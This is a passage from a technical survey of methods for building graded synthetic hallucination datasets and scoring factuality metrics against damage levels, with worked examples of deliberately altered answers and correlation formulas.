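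The method suits answers of a certain length. An answer with only three usable spans cannot fill four groups, so at least one round would have nothing to change. For their test set, Gharsallah and colleagues took 100 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches, and used only reference answers of 250 to 700 characters. Even within that range, they warn, a few errors damage a long, detailed answer less than a short one. The pipeline also needs a good parser for the language, whereas a prompt with written level definitions only needs a model that writes the language well.

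### Replacing whole sentences

Counting facts requires deciding where one fact ends and the next begins. Jing, Billa and Godbout (2024), in *On A Scale From 1 to 5*, considered that boundary too fuzzy in summaries and counted sentences instead. Their texts came from products of Expedia, the travel company they work for, and consisted of summaries of customer-service conversations, short summaries of reviews, and property descriptions. These contained too few hallucinations to test metrics with, so the researchers had GPT-4o write some.

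GPT-4o produced two altered versions of each sentence. The intrinsic version changes a fact, and the extrinsic version keeps the sentence as it is but adds outside knowledge. For example, one original sentence gives the total charge for a booking as 1,078.84 Canadian dollars. The intrinsic version changes the amount to 899.50 dollars, while the extrinsic version keeps the correct amount and adds that this is roughly the price of a new iPhone 14.

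To grade the damage, Jing and colleagues took the 51 conversation summaries that had exactly five sentences and replaced one to five randomly chosen sentences with their twins. They did this once with intrinsic twins and once with extrinsic ones. The damage is

hallucination percentage = 100 × replaced sentences / all sentences

so each replacement adds 20 points, from 0% for the original summary to 100% when all five sentences are twins. Counting the original, every summary yields 11 texts, or 561 in total.

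The technique needs no parser or ranking, and the model has to write each twin only once. Five sentences with one twin each can be combined in 32 ways, so a researcher could make many more texts from the same material, for example to test whether a metric detects an error in the last sentence as readily as one in the first.

A score of 100% means that every sentence contains something unsupported, which is much milder than complete invention. The sentence with the wrong price still correctly reports a booking and a charge for it, and a summary made entirely of extrinsic twins keeps all its original facts. In Meta-Judge, the most damaged answer is supposed to be completely wrong, so the top levels of the two scales represent very different amounts of error.

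Some of the fuzziness that Jing and colleagues wanted to avoid also remains within individual sentences. They asked GPT-4o to modify one piece of fact, but in one of their property examples it changed four: size, number of bedrooms, type of property and distance. A "cozy 1-bedroom vacation home" that was "steps to" One World Trade Center became a spacious three-bedroom apartment miles away from it. The scale counts this as one damaged sentence, the same as the booking with a single wrong number.

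The intrinsic and extrinsic percentages are not equivalent either. Replacing one sentence lowered GPT-4's average rating from 4.90 to 3.23 out of 5 when the twin was intrinsic, but only to 4.13 when it was extrinsic. This is partly because the grading instructions were more lenient toward unverifiable additions than toward contradictions. Still, an invented remark about an iPhone would do a traveler less harm than a wrong price, so a scale that mixed both types would need to treat them differently.

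Another disadvantage of extrinsic twins is that their length rises with the damage level, because adding information makes a sentence longer. The booking sentence grows from 9 words to 21. A metric that just gave shorter summaries higher scores would therefore seem to detect extrinsic hallucinations. Meta-Judge limits the length of damaged summaries, which guards against the same problem.

Finally, the size of each step depends on the number of sentences. A four-sentence text can be graded only in steps of 25 points, and a one-sentence text can only be clean or fully damaged. Jing and colleagues' review summaries average 1.16 sentences, so most of them can't be graded this way.

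### Grading by extent

Another option is to grade severity by how much text the damage covers. *SciHallu* (Hossain, Ray Choudhury and Alhoori, 2025) does this for academic writing, with 66,552 paragraphs collected from 2,377 papers in computer science, health sciences, and the humanities and social sciences. The papers date from 2018 to 2021, before researchers commonly wrote with language models, so the original paragraphs are unlikely to contain a model's hallucinations.

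The researchers randomly divided the paragraphs into four equal groups. One group received no hallucinations, and the other three received hallucinations at the token, sentence or paragraph level. Token-level hallucinations are inserted words or phrases that do not belong. Sentence-level hallucinations are statements that are false or conflict with the surrounding text. Paragraph-level hallucinations are broader, such as a drift away from the topic or a significant change to the facts throughout.

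Hossain and colleagues also gave each damaged paragraph a random noise level from 1 to 3, which sets how much the meaning should change. Level 1 calls for subtle substitutions with minimal effect on the main point, level 2 for noticeable errors that could mislead an inattentive reader, and level 3 for substantial distortion. GPT-4o-mini then wrote the new version. The researchers gave it the paper's title and abstract for token-level damage and the neighboring paragraphs for larger damage, which helped it write text that conflicted with the context. It also made small, harmless edits to the paragraphs in the group without hallucinations, so the false paragraphs cannot be identified by machine wording alone.

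There was no limit on the number of edits. A paragraph with token-level damage could contain one wrong term or ten and get the same label, so the extent label is not a count of errors. It isn't a reliable ranking of severity either. Three extents and three noise levels give nine combinations, and the definitions don't establish whether a few words that seriously distort a finding are worse than a mild change of theme across the whole paragraph. Some combinations are hard to satisfy, such as paragraph-level damage at noise level 1, which is supposed to cause broad inconsistencies but leave the main point nearly intact.

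The way the researchers selected the texts may have narrowed the differences between noise levels. GPT-4o-mini wrote five candidates for each paragraph, and for the damaged groups the researchers kept the one with the lowest value of

W = (P + S₁ + S₂) / 3

Here P is the perplexity, scaled between 0 and 1, which is low when a language model assigns the wording high probability. S₁ is the candidate's similarity in meaning to the original paragraph, and S₂ is its similarity to the abstract. Selecting for low W therefore favors fluent text that differs greatly in meaning from the original. This makes sense for noise level 3, but the same rule applied to level 1, where the change was meant to be slight, so the selected "low noise" paragraphs are probably more damaged than the prompt's typical output.

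Paragraphs still became less similar to their originals as the noise level rose, and those with paragraph-level damage differed most. So the instructions had some effect, though a similarity score can stay high even when a finding is reversed. After a check by a second model and three annotators, Hossain and colleagues kept 62,596 paragraphs.

### When the measures disagree

Severity can mean the number of errors, the size of each error, the importance of the affected facts or the share of the text that contains errors. These often increase together, but not always. Suppose somebody asks how far away the Moon is, and the reference answer has four sentences: "The Moon is 384,400 km from Earth on average. Its diameter is 3,474 km. It completes an orbit in 27.3 days. Apollo 11 landed there in July 1969." The table compares two versions of this answer with errors added.

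| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Diameter of 3,501 km, orbit of 27.9 days, landing in June 1969 | Distance of 38,440 km |
| Number of wrong facts | 3 | 1 |
| Share of sentences affected | 75% | 25% |
| Size of the errors | About 2% or less for the measurements, one month for the landing | Too low by a factor of ten |
| Answer to the question | Right | Wrong |

Version A has more errors, and they affect a larger share of its sentences, but the errors in version B are larger and more important. A metric that treats each sentence as one claim would score version A as one-quarter correct and version B as three-quarters correct, even though the person who asked the question would be much better off with version A.

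*All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset built around this problem, with long answers to 6,733 questions and two altered versions of each answer. GPT-4o identified the piece of information that mattered most for the question, then removed it in one version and falsified it in the other, with as few other changes as possible. In an answer about which tribe Geronimo belonged to, for instance, it changed "Apache" to "Sioux". Each false version therefore has nominally one error, which is always in the information most important to the question.

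Getting the answer wrong has little effect on a score averaged over all claims. For questions with one definite answer, the long responses contained about 22 claims, so one false claim lowers the score by about 4.5 percentage points. The measured share of supported claims fell somewhat more, from 82.6% to 76.6%, but this is still a small penalty for a wrong answer. Wanner and colleagues propose having a model label each claim as vital, okay or less important to the question, then scoring only the vital ones.

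This works best when the question has a clear answer. For open-ended requests such as a biography, the model labeled about 11 of 29 claims as vital. Wanner and colleagues acknowledge that there is no rule for deciding whether a person's birthplace matters more than their occupation. Summaries have the same problem, because they often don't answer a specific question.

Gharsallah and colleagues also rank facts by importance, but they use the ranking to spread important facts evenly over the levels, so importance does not increase from A1 to A4. Because of the shuffle, the most important fact can fall into any round. In the first of the two examples above, the Senate question asks who breaks a tie, and the answer still names the Vice President at A4, after about ten changes. According to the PyPI page, the pipeline will not alter this phrase, which is the subject of its sentence. The "Jeanie"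 question asks who wrote the text, and the answer names the wrong person at A1, after about three changes. Someone asking these questions would be right to prefer the Senate answer at A4 to the "Jeanie" answer at A1.

So the levels are much better for ranking versions of one answer than for comparing answers to different questions. A metric could reasonably score the wrong songwriter below the garbled Senate answer, even though the damage levels rank the Senate answer as worse.

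The size of a factual change is harder to control than the number of changes, because size has a natural unit only when the fact is a quantity. In HaluCheck, Qiu and colleagues can grade a wrong number by how far off it is, but they grade a wrong name by its similarity to the original, so a similar name counts as only a moderate error. But a similar name can do just as much harm. For example, sending a patient to the wrong doctor in the right hospital is no better than sending them to someone who isn't a doctor, and the mistake is harder to notice.

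An older approach combines number and size in one score. Xu, Tuan and colleagues (2022), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, made up to five random edits to a sentence, each in a part that the earlier edits had not touched. After every edit, an entailment model compared the sentence with its previous version. If each version entailed the other with a probability of at least 0.9, the edit counted as minor and cost 1 point. Otherwise it was severe and cost 5. The total is

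score = −(minor edits) − 5 × (severe edits)

and lies between −25 and 0. In one example, four edits add up to −12, which means two minor and two severe ones. The weights come from Multidimensional Quality Metrics, a scheme in which human experts mark errors in translations.

The score separates edits that change the meaning from edits that don't, such as a misplaced comma, but it hardly separates factual errors from one another. A diameter of 3,501 km does not entail one of 3,474 km, so an accurate entailment model would rate every error in the Moon example as severe. Version A, which has the correct distance, would again score worse than version B, at −15 against −5.

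Better weights would have to reflect how much an error matters to the reader, and there is no agreed way to set them. Wanner and colleagues tried a version of their metric in which each claim counts slightly less than the one ranked above it, but they consider its underlying assumption too strong for most cases. They leave the choice of weights open because the values would have to match users' preferences and might differ between types of question.

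## Checking that a text has the damage its label says

A damage level records what the model was told to do, which it may not have done. Suppose a prompt asks for one wrong date and the model returns the answer unchanged. The answer still gets a pseudo-label of 3, as if it contained the error, so a metric that correctly gives it full marks looks insensitive to errors. Rare, random failures lower every metric's correlation with the labels by a similar amount, so the ranking of the metrics mostly stays the same. Failures that cluster in one kind of text, such as short answers, are more serious because they can lower some metrics' correlations more than others.

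### How often the requested error is there

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) notes that the amount of noise in automatically labeled training data is often unknown. Xu, Hu and colleagues are among the few who measured it, in *HAD* (2025). They had GPT-4o insert errors of 11 types into correct summaries, answers, stories and other texts. GPT-4o then checked the results against written criteria and passed 82.3% of them. They also checked a sample of 1,240 items themselves, with two people judging each item independently, and only 66.37% met the requirements.

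The sample seems to have come from texts that had already passed GPT-4o's check, so the check probably missed many failures. But a text could fail because it contained the wrong type of error or because GPT-4o had marked the wrong words as the error, so the result doesn't mean that a third of the texts were undamaged.

In *ToolHACE*, Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues (2026) found far fewer bad labels in a dataset about tools, which are external programs that a language model calls before it answers. They mostly made one narrowly defined edit, often to the tool's output rather than the answer, instead of asking a model to write a wrong answer freely. In one example, the answer correctly reports a color converter's output as red 184, green 147 and blue 115. A program then changes the output to 95, 72 and 54, which makes the unchanged answer wrong.

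Ten annotators each reviewed 50 examples from the dataset and agreed with 90% to 97% of the labels, depending on the class. Most disagreements were about borderline cases. The two projects' results are only roughly comparable, because they used different criteria and ToolHACE includes some errors that models made without being asked to. Still, it makes sense that a small, defined edit is more reliable than a free rewrite.

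A check by several models is not automatically more trustworthy. Ivanov and colleagues report keeping the 90.6% of test examples that at least two of three model judges confirmed, so at least two judges must have rejected the other 9.4%. But they also report that the individual judges rejected only 0.3%, 3.2% and 4% of examples. Those rates add up to 7.5%, so two or more judges can have rejected the same example in at most 3.75% of cases. At least one of the reported figures must be wrong or measure something else.

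### A blind comparison with an expert

Gharsallah and colleagues compared their pipeline with a human expert, who wrote answers A0 to A4 for 20 questions. This gave 100 pairs of expert and pipeline texts. Two evaluators saw each pair side by side, without knowing which text was the expert's. They chose the text that better fitted the intended level, or accepted or rejected both.

The A0 paraphrases were ties in 95% of cases, so the researchers left them out of the main analysis. The table shows the verdicts on the other 80 pairs, with one evaluator's in the rows and the other's in the columns.

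| | Pipeline better | Both good | Both bad | Expert better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline better | 6 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Both good | 7 | 32 | 0 | 5 |
| Both bad | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Expert better | 2 | 8 | 0 | 3 |

Each pair scored +1 if the pipeline was preferred, −1 if the expert was preferred, and 0 for a tie or opposite preferences. The mean score was 0.125, with a lower confidence bound of 0.025 at the 90% level.

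Gharsallah and colleagues used these numbers for a *non-inferiority* test, which checks whether the data rule out a disadvantage larger than an acceptable margin. An ordinary significance test may find no difference between two methods only because the sample is small. The researchers set the margin at −0.1 in advance, equivalent to the expert winning eight more pairs than the pipeline out of 80. The lower bound of 0.025 is well above the margin, so the pipeline passed.

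They also report that 82.5% of the pairs were ties, but the table shows that these 66 ties include 34 pairs for which one evaluator had a preference and the other accepted both versions. The mean counts those 34 pairs as preferences, which is why the two figures seem inconsistent. Counted that way, the pipeline won 27 pairs and the expert 17, and (27 − 17) / 80 = 0.125. If only shared preferences counted, the pipeline would have won six pairs and the expert three, for a mean of about 0.04 and a lower bound of roughly −0.01. The pipeline would still pass, but its apparent lead over the expert would mostly disappear.

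The evaluators rarely agreed much more than chance would predict, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.113. They gave the same verdict on 41 of the 80 pairs, when chance alone would produce about 36. Both had a preference in only 11 pairs, and they chose the same version in nine of those and opposite versions in two. They mostly disagreed about whether there was any difference worth noting, so there is little evidence that they applied the same standard.

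The test also provides little evidence about the quality of the levels themselves. A pipeline can match an expert when both do the job badly. The evaluators also knew which level each text was supposed to represent, so they didn't have to work out the order from the texts alone. They had no instructions for answers like the one about Senate ties, in which the details change but the answer to the question stays correct. One evaluator might accept such a text because it contains the right number of errors, while another might reject it as too accurate.

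Finally, the 80 pairs contain less information than 80 independent pairs would, because they come from only 20 questions and each level repeats the errors of the previous one. Gharsallah and colleagues estimate that the test had a 77% chance of detecting non-inferiority and recommend a larger sample of about 50 examples.

### Where the damage goes wrong

The paraphrase at level 0 can already introduce an error. In the Sydney Opera House example, a model might write that the building "was completed" on 20 October 1973, not that the Queen opened it that day. This looks like a harmless rewording but describes a different event. In Meta-Judge, the mistake would affect only one text, but in Gharsallah and colleagues' pipeline all the damaged answers would inherit it from A0. Their order would stay the same, but even the supposedly clean answer would contain an error.

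Edits can also leave the key fact unchanged, as they did in the Senate answer. In the Korea example, the question was when the country separated into North and South. A1 shortens the Japanese occupation from 35 to 25 years and moves the dividing line from the 38th to the 36th parallel, but the year of separation stays at 1945 until A3, which changes it to 1950. A1 and A2 therefore contain errors but still give the right date.

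The contradictions that edits create, as in the "Jeanie" answer, can also disappear as the damage grows. In A1 of the Independence Day answer, the Declaration is adopted on August 5, but Congress still votes "two days earlier, on July 2". In A3, the vote is on August 2, "several days" before August 5, so that contradiction is gone. A metric sensitive to contradictions could therefore score A1 as worse than A3, although A3 contains more errors.

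A model may also refuse the task or copy the reference. Most metrics give a refusal a low score, so the metric appears to succeed at level 5 and fail at level 1, although it detected no false statement in either case. A copy has no damage but is labeled as damaged. A program can easily find both problems by searching for the stock phrases that refusals tend to use and comparing each output with the reference. Eigler and colleagues' translation prompt forbids exact copies of the reference, but their prompts for answers and summaries do not.

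Levels also merge when the answer is a single name. If the reference answer to "What is the capital of Slovakia?" is "Bratislava", the model has no minor adjectives to drop at level 1. Omitting the name at level 2 leaves at most something like "a city on the Danube". At levels 3, 4 and 5, the model can only name another place. That is why Eigler and colleagues could use the same kind of edit as an example of level 3 in one prompt (Košice) and of level 5 in another (the African elephant).

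Merged levels limit the score that even a perfect metric can get. If a dataset contains only one-name answers, with equal numbers at each level, a metric that gives 1 to every true answer (levels 0 to 2) and 0 to every false one (levels 3 to 5) makes no mistakes. But its Spearman correlation with the six levels is only about 0.88. A metric that makes finer distinctions could score higher by responding to irrelevant differences between wrong names. It would be better to use two or three levels for short answers, or to leave such answers out, as Gharsallah and colleagues did.

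### Surface cues

A text can contain exactly the right errors and still make a poor test if something else, most often length, changes with them. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) examined HaluEval, a widely used benchmark whose question-answering part pairs accurate answers with hallucinated ones. The accurate answers average 2.3 words and the hallucinated ones 11.2.

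The researchers trained a simple classifier on six features of each answer, covering length, negation, hedging and word choice. Without the question as input, it separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.973. A metric could therefore score almost perfectly on this test by rating short answers higher. On MedHallu, a medical benchmark with model-written hallucinations, the same six features gave an AUROC of 0.821 and word count alone gave 0.710, so length was not the only cue there.

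Stock phrases are another cue. In one class of ToolHACE, the answers offer an action the model has no tool for, such as booking a flight. Before the researchers corrected the data, 99% of these answers ended with an offer beginning "Would you like". A classifier could have learned to identify the class by that phrase without checking the list of tools.

Damaged text may also read less well. Gharsallah and colleagues prompt for natural language, but their published answers contain "On that moment", "took influence of separate areas" and "a parlor song song". None of these errors appears in the corresponding A0. Invented details can also be oddly specific. A metric could penalize the beaches in Eigler and colleagues' Ostrava example without checking which city is the Czech capital.

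Word overlap is harder to avoid, because replacing a fact means replacing words. The A0 answer about Korea has 49 words. A1 keeps 47 of them in place, A2 keeps 45, A3 keeps 43 and A4 keeps 41. A program that only counted words shared with A0 would rank all five answers correctly, even though it could not distinguish a false date from a synonym. The same program would be much less useful on ordinary system outputs, which may use different words for the same facts.

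Real metrics appear to benefit from such shortcuts. Ramprasad and Wallace trained a small neural network to predict human factuality labels from surface features alone, then used its predictions to sort other summaries by difficulty. All six metrics they tested did worse on summaries the network mislabeled with high confidence than on those it labeled correctly. The mislabeled summaries may also have been harder for other reasons, so the drop doesn't measure exactly how much the metrics relied on surface features.

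Length can also be a real clue to hallucination. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that simple measures of answer length rivaled more complex hallucination detectors on answers that two language models wrote without any instruction to err. If wrong answers tend to differ in length in normal use, length can help a detector find them. But measuring length doesn't check any facts, and the advantage could vanish with a new model or a request for shorter answers.

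A natural test for graded data is to predict the level from surface features. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) did this for texts written at five degrees of warmth. A classifier using word count, punctuation, pronouns and similar features identified the exact degree 43.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing if the degrees are equally common. Word count alone reached 23.6%, although the warmest text was longer than the coldest in 79.5% of cases. Checking one feature at a time can therefore miss differences that a classifier can detect by combining features.

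Researchers have removed cues in several ways. Namjoo and colleagues repeatedly deleted the pairs that contributed most to the classifier's success. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, this lowered the AUROC from 0.715 to 0.528, close to chance, but kept only 476 of 790 pairs. Ivanov and colleagues instead added "Would you like" offers to correct examples too, along with the tools needed to carry them out. To remove the length cue, they kept suspiciously long or short answers word for word and changed the context so that each answer became correct. The same answer then appears with both labels, so a classifier can't use its length to tell which one applies.

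Graded answers could have a similar control. For each damaged text, a researcher could add a version with the same number of words changed but all its facts intact, for instance with "country" changed to "nation" in the Korea answer. A metric that lowers both scores equally is responding to the rewording. Gharsallah and colleagues mention fact-preserving edits as a natural next step for their pipeline.

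Synthetic errors can pass a test of surface features and still differ from real ones. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark of invented citations, compared synthetic and real errors by title length, number of authors and year, and found no significant difference for six of nine error types. There were only about 5 to 20 real examples per type, so the test could easily have missed a difference. *HALLMARK* explicitly does not claim that the two kinds of error are equivalent.

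### Errors written by people

BUMP, the set of 889 summary pairs mentioned earlier, avoids some of these problems by having people make a single small change to each summary. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2022) recruited editors through Amazon's crowdsourcing service to change reference summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. The editors had to introduce a particular type of error, such as a wrong place or an unclear pronoun, in 693 pairs and could introduce any error in the other 196.

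The two versions in a pair are nearly identical in length and style, so a difference in score is easier to attribute to the error. The edited summary is also less faithful than the original, even if the original already contained a mistake. Summaries in existing machine-written collections can't be compared as cleanly because they differ in length, content and number of errors. This was one of Ma and colleagues' main reasons for using human edits. They also wanted to know whether metrics could detect errors in human writing.

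Gharsallah and colleagues use human edits because they say human and machine errors differ systematically. Ma and colleagues did find such a difference, but the machine errors they compared came from systems meant to summarize correctly. A summarization model assigned the human edits a lower probability than its own summaries, and metrics were worse at detecting them. Most metrics had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.70 on BUMP, the human-edited dataset, compared with 0.70 to 0.84 on a similar set of machine summaries. The study didn't test errors that a language model was asked to insert, so it doesn't show that those errors differ from human ones.

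People don't always follow instructions either. Ma and colleagues checked every edit by their paid editors and found that 16% of those with a required error type contained a different type. A frequent mistake was using a word from the article when the instructions called for new information. A language model that sometimes misses the requested error may therefore be no worse than a paid editor. But Ma and colleagues corrected the labels by hand, which is impractical for a very large dataset.

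The freely chosen errors were often subtler. In a summary about a couple who love the 1960s, an editor with a required error type replaced the woman's name with "Tim Horton", and 11 of 12 metrics scored the original higher. Another editor, free to choose the error type, replaced her old record player with a black-and-white television, which fits the period, and only four metrics scored the original higher. The article supports neither detail. An error that fits the context is a better test of fact-checking, so it makes sense to check how well each replacement fits as well as whether it is false.

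### A practical check

No single study provides a complete procedure, but the methods above can be combined. The step that takes the least compute is removing refusals, exact copies, and texts in the wrong language or of the wrong length, which a program can find without a language model.

An entailment model can then compare each remaining text with its reference in both directions. A faithful paraphrase and its reference entail each other. If the text has only lost a detail, the reference still entails the text, but the text no longer entails the reference, so the comparison also distinguishes omissions from errors.

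| What happened to the text | Does the reference entail the text? | Does the text entail the reference? |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful paraphrase | Yes | Yes |
| Detail omitted | Yes | No |
| Unsupported detail added | No | Yes |
| Fact replaced by a false one | No | No |

On Meta-Judge's scale for answers, level 0 should match the first row, levels 1 and 2 the second, and levels 3 to 5 the last. A level 1 text that only rephrases the reference may match the first row, since the definition allows simpler wording. The drifted paraphrase of the Opera House answer should fail the entailment test in both directions, because completion and opening are different events. Entailment models make mistakes, so it is worth rechecking a level 0 text that fails before discarding it.

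An entailment check can't distinguish a text with one error from a text with five, so checking the higher levels requires counting claims. The simplest way is to split the reference into claims once, then mark each as preserved, missing or false in every damaged version. A separate search for new claims finds invented additions. The number of false claims should rise with the level, and if the prompt specified a number, the count should match it.

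Automatic error counts tend to be too low. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) had a language model insert 904 errors into 100 texts, and an automated checking pipeline found 729 of them, or 80.6%. If misses are independent, a checker with that rate would overlook at least one error in about 35% of texts with two errors. Some of the 175 apparent misses may have been edits that didn't make the text false. A difference of one claim between neighboring levels is therefore weak evidence that their damage differs. It helps to compare the wording directly and check only the passages that changed.

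Next, a second model can compare two versions of the same text and choose the less accurate one. It should be different from the generator, so that no model judges its own output. It should be given the reference but not the damage levels, and it should compare each pair in both orders, since models may favor whichever text comes first. The results for neighboring levels matter most. Almost any judge can tell a paraphrase from a complete fabrication, so an average over all pairs could look good even if levels 2 and 3 were indistinguishable.

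The last step is a human check of a random sample that includes every level and both short and long texts. At least two people should receive the versions of each answer in random order, without labels, and sort them from most to least accurate. There are 120 ways to order five versions, so a correct order is unlikely to be luck. If they often disagree about the same two levels, those levels are probably too similar to keep as separate levels. Estimating the failure rate also requires a fairly large sample, because ten failures in 100 texts are compatible with a true rate from about 5% to 18%.

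When one version fails the check, a researcher can generate it again or remove the whole series for that question. Removing only the failed text would leave different questions at different levels, so a metric's average score could change between levels because some questions are harder. Automatic filtering also biases both test and training data, because it tends to keep the errors that the checking model can recognize and remove the subtlest ones.

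## Scoring a metric against the damage levels

Once the damaged texts have passed their checks, the metric being tested scores each text, and a formula measures how well the scores agree with the damage levels. Researchers use several formulas, and the same metric can look excellent under one and mediocre under another.

### Five conditions for a factuality metric

Gabriel and colleagues set five conditions for a metric that compares a summary with its source:

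- Boundedness: the score of a summary lies between the score of an unrelated summary and the score of the reference.
- Sensitivity: the score follows the summary's level of factuality.
- Robustness: the metric responds to different types of factual error.
- Generality: the other conditions hold across different kinds of text, such as news and dialogue.
- Human correlation: the score agrees with people's judgments of factuality.

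One sensitivity test injected up to three errors into 500 reference summaries from each of three collections, then calculated the Pearson correlation between the number of errors and the metric's average score at each of the three error levels. A sensitive metric gets a correlation near −1.

ROUGE-1 failed this condition on BBC summaries, where its scores rose with the damage level, as described earlier. ROUGE-L failed too, rising from 9.32 for the untouched summaries to 9.55 at the highest level, with a correlation of 1.00 in the wrong direction. Both metrics fell as they should when the errors were wrong names, but failed on other errors, such as negated verbs. One likely reason is that changing "bought" to "did not buy" adds common words, which a long article probably contains. ROUGE-2 fell slightly on the same summaries, presumably because the new word pairs were less likely to occur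 in the article.

Gabriel and colleagues found that ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L again rose with the number of errors in 250 BBC summaries written by a model and checked by people. But both correlations were only 0.07, too weak to distinguish from zero.

A correlation over three averages is also a crude measure, because almost any steady change produces a value near 1 or −1, however small. On CNN and Daily Mail summaries, ROUGE-1 had a correlation of 0.96 even though its average rose only from 14.37 to 14.38. Testing for statistical significance doesn't solve this, since the result depends on how straight the line is rather than how steep. With three points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.997 to be significant at the 5% level.

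The bounds from the first condition show how much a metric's score falls better than the correlation does. For wrong names in BBC summaries, BERTScore and the question-based metric FEQA both had a correlation of −1.00. But between the untouched summaries and the highest error level, FEQA's score fell by 45% of the distance between its upper and lower bounds, while BERTScore's fell by only 15%.

The summaries also had fewer errors than their levels suggest. For errors that didn't involve names, BBC summaries at level 3 had 1.28 errors on average, and about 15% were unchanged. The summaries are one sentence long, so the program probably often ran out of suitable words to alter.

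### The formulas

The table shows invented scores from one metric for three reference answers, each with a paraphrase at level 0 and three damaged versions.

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Answer B | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Answer C | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The metric orders the versions of A and B correctly but reverses levels 1 and 2 of C.

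**Spearman correlation** compares the ranks of the scores with the ranks of the levels. Damage goes up as quality goes down, so Eigler and colleagues put a minus sign in front of the levels, which makes 1 the best possible value. Gharsallah and colleagues leave the levels as they are, so their best value is −1. The calculations below all use the minus sign. If there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

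where *n* is the number of texts and *d* is the difference between a text's two ranks. In answer C, two texts are each one rank out of place, so ρ = 1 − 6 × 2 / (4 × 15) = 0.8. With ties, tied texts share their average rank, and Spearman is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. A metric that scored four versions 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96 would get a perfect 1, even though the differences are too small to be of much use.

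**Pearson correlation** uses the scores themselves:

r = −Σ(l − l̄)(s − s̄) / √(Σ(l − l̄)² × Σ(s − s̄)²)

where *l* is a text's level, *s* is its score, and the bars mark averages. A metric gets 1 only if its score drops by the same amount at every step. Scores of 1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 are in perfect order but have a Pearson correlation of 0.88.

Whether the uneven drop is a fault depends on the scale. Equal drops are reasonable to expect if every level adds the same number of comparable errors. But Meta-Judge's levels are ordered categories, and there is no reason removing a name should lower the score exactly as much as replacing one, so Spearman correlation suits them better.

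**Kendall correlation** counts pairs of texts. In a version called tau-b, which allows for ties,

τ = (C − D) / √(N₁ × N₂)

where *C* is the number of pairs that the metric puts in the right order, *D* the number it reverses, *N*₁ the number of pairs with different levels and *N*₂ the number with different scores. Answer C has six pairs, five in the right order and one reversed, so τ = 4/6 = 0.67.

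Ties matter most for LLM judges that give whole-number grades. A judge that graded five increasingly damaged answers 5, 5, 4, 3 and 3 would reverse no pairs, but its tau-b would be 0.89 because it failed to separate two of the pairs. If it graded all five answers 3, tau-b would be undefined because the formula would divide by zero. Leaving such questions out of the average would inflate the judge's score, since it failed to distinguish any of their answers.

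**The share of reversed pairs** is *D* / *N*₁, and is the easiest result to explain to someone who doesn't know statistics. Within the three answers, the metric reverses one pair out of 18, or 6%. When there are no ties, τ equals 1 minus twice this share, so a Kendall correlation of 0.95 means 2.5% of pairs are in the wrong order. It helps to report the share of ties too, because a metric that gave every text the same score would reverse no pairs.

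**The mean change per step** is the average score at the highest level minus the average at level 0, divided by the number of steps. Here it is (0.40 − 0.90) / 3 = −0.17. Unlike a correlation, it measures how far the score moves. But the scores at the levels in between cancel out, so a metric could stay flat for two steps, drop only at the last one and get the same result. Listing the change at each step (−0.20, −0.10 and −0.20) avoids this. Metrics also use different ranges, so comparing them requires dividing each mean change by something like the distance between Gabriel and colleagues' bounds.

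**AUROC between adjacent levels** is the probability that a randomly chosen text from one level scores higher than a randomly chosen text from the next level up, with ties counting as half. Each pair of levels in the example gives nine comparisons. The metric orders seven correctly for levels 0 and 1, six for levels 1 and 2, and seven for levels 2 and 3, so the values are 0.78, 0.67 and 0.78. These values show which levels the metric separates least well, which a single correlation can't show. The AUROC between levels 0 and 3 is 1, so a test with only clean and badly damaged texts would have shown no problem.

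### Pooled and per-question correlation

A researcher also has to decide which texts to compare. A *pooled* correlation treats all the texts in the dataset as one list. For a *per-question* correlation, the researcher calculates a correlation across the versions of each answer and then averages the results. Gabriel and colleagues average the scores before calculating the correlation. The three methods give very different results on the invented scores.

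| | All 12 texts pooled | Each answer separately, then averaged | Level averages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman | 0.73 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Pearson | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Kendall (tau-b) | 0.60 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Reversed pairs | 17% | 6% | 0% |

The pooled values are lower mainly because the metric scores answer A too high. The most damaged version of A scores 0.76, more than the level 1 version of B. Pooling counts that as a mistake, whereas the per-question method never compares the two texts. Averaging by level hides both this inconsistency and the reversal in answer C.

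Every answer in the example has one text at each level, so the metric's tendency to score some answers higher than others adds noise but no trend. If a quality check has removed some of the texts, pooling can also make the metric look better than it is. For example, if most of the surviving level 3 texts belonged to questions on which the metric always gives low scores, the pooled correlation would rise even though the metric was no better at detecting damage.

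The right choice depends partly on how people will use the metric. Someone who wants to flag every answer that scores below 0.5 needs scores that mean the same thing for every question, and pooling tests that. Someone who wants to pick the best of several answers to one question only needs the metric to rank those answers correctly. A metric can do well at one of these tasks and poorly at the other. Gharsallah and colleagues point out that on BUMP, the collection of human-edited summary pairs, the metrics that best separated faithful from unfaithful summaries overall were not always the ones that most consistently gave the higher score to the better summary in a pair.

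The choice also depends on whether the damage levels are comparable between questions. The Senate and "Jeanie" answers showed that counting facts does not make them so, which makes the per-question method fairer for Gharsallah and colleagues' pipeline. Eigler and colleagues pool their texts and rely on the written level definitions to make the levels comparable.

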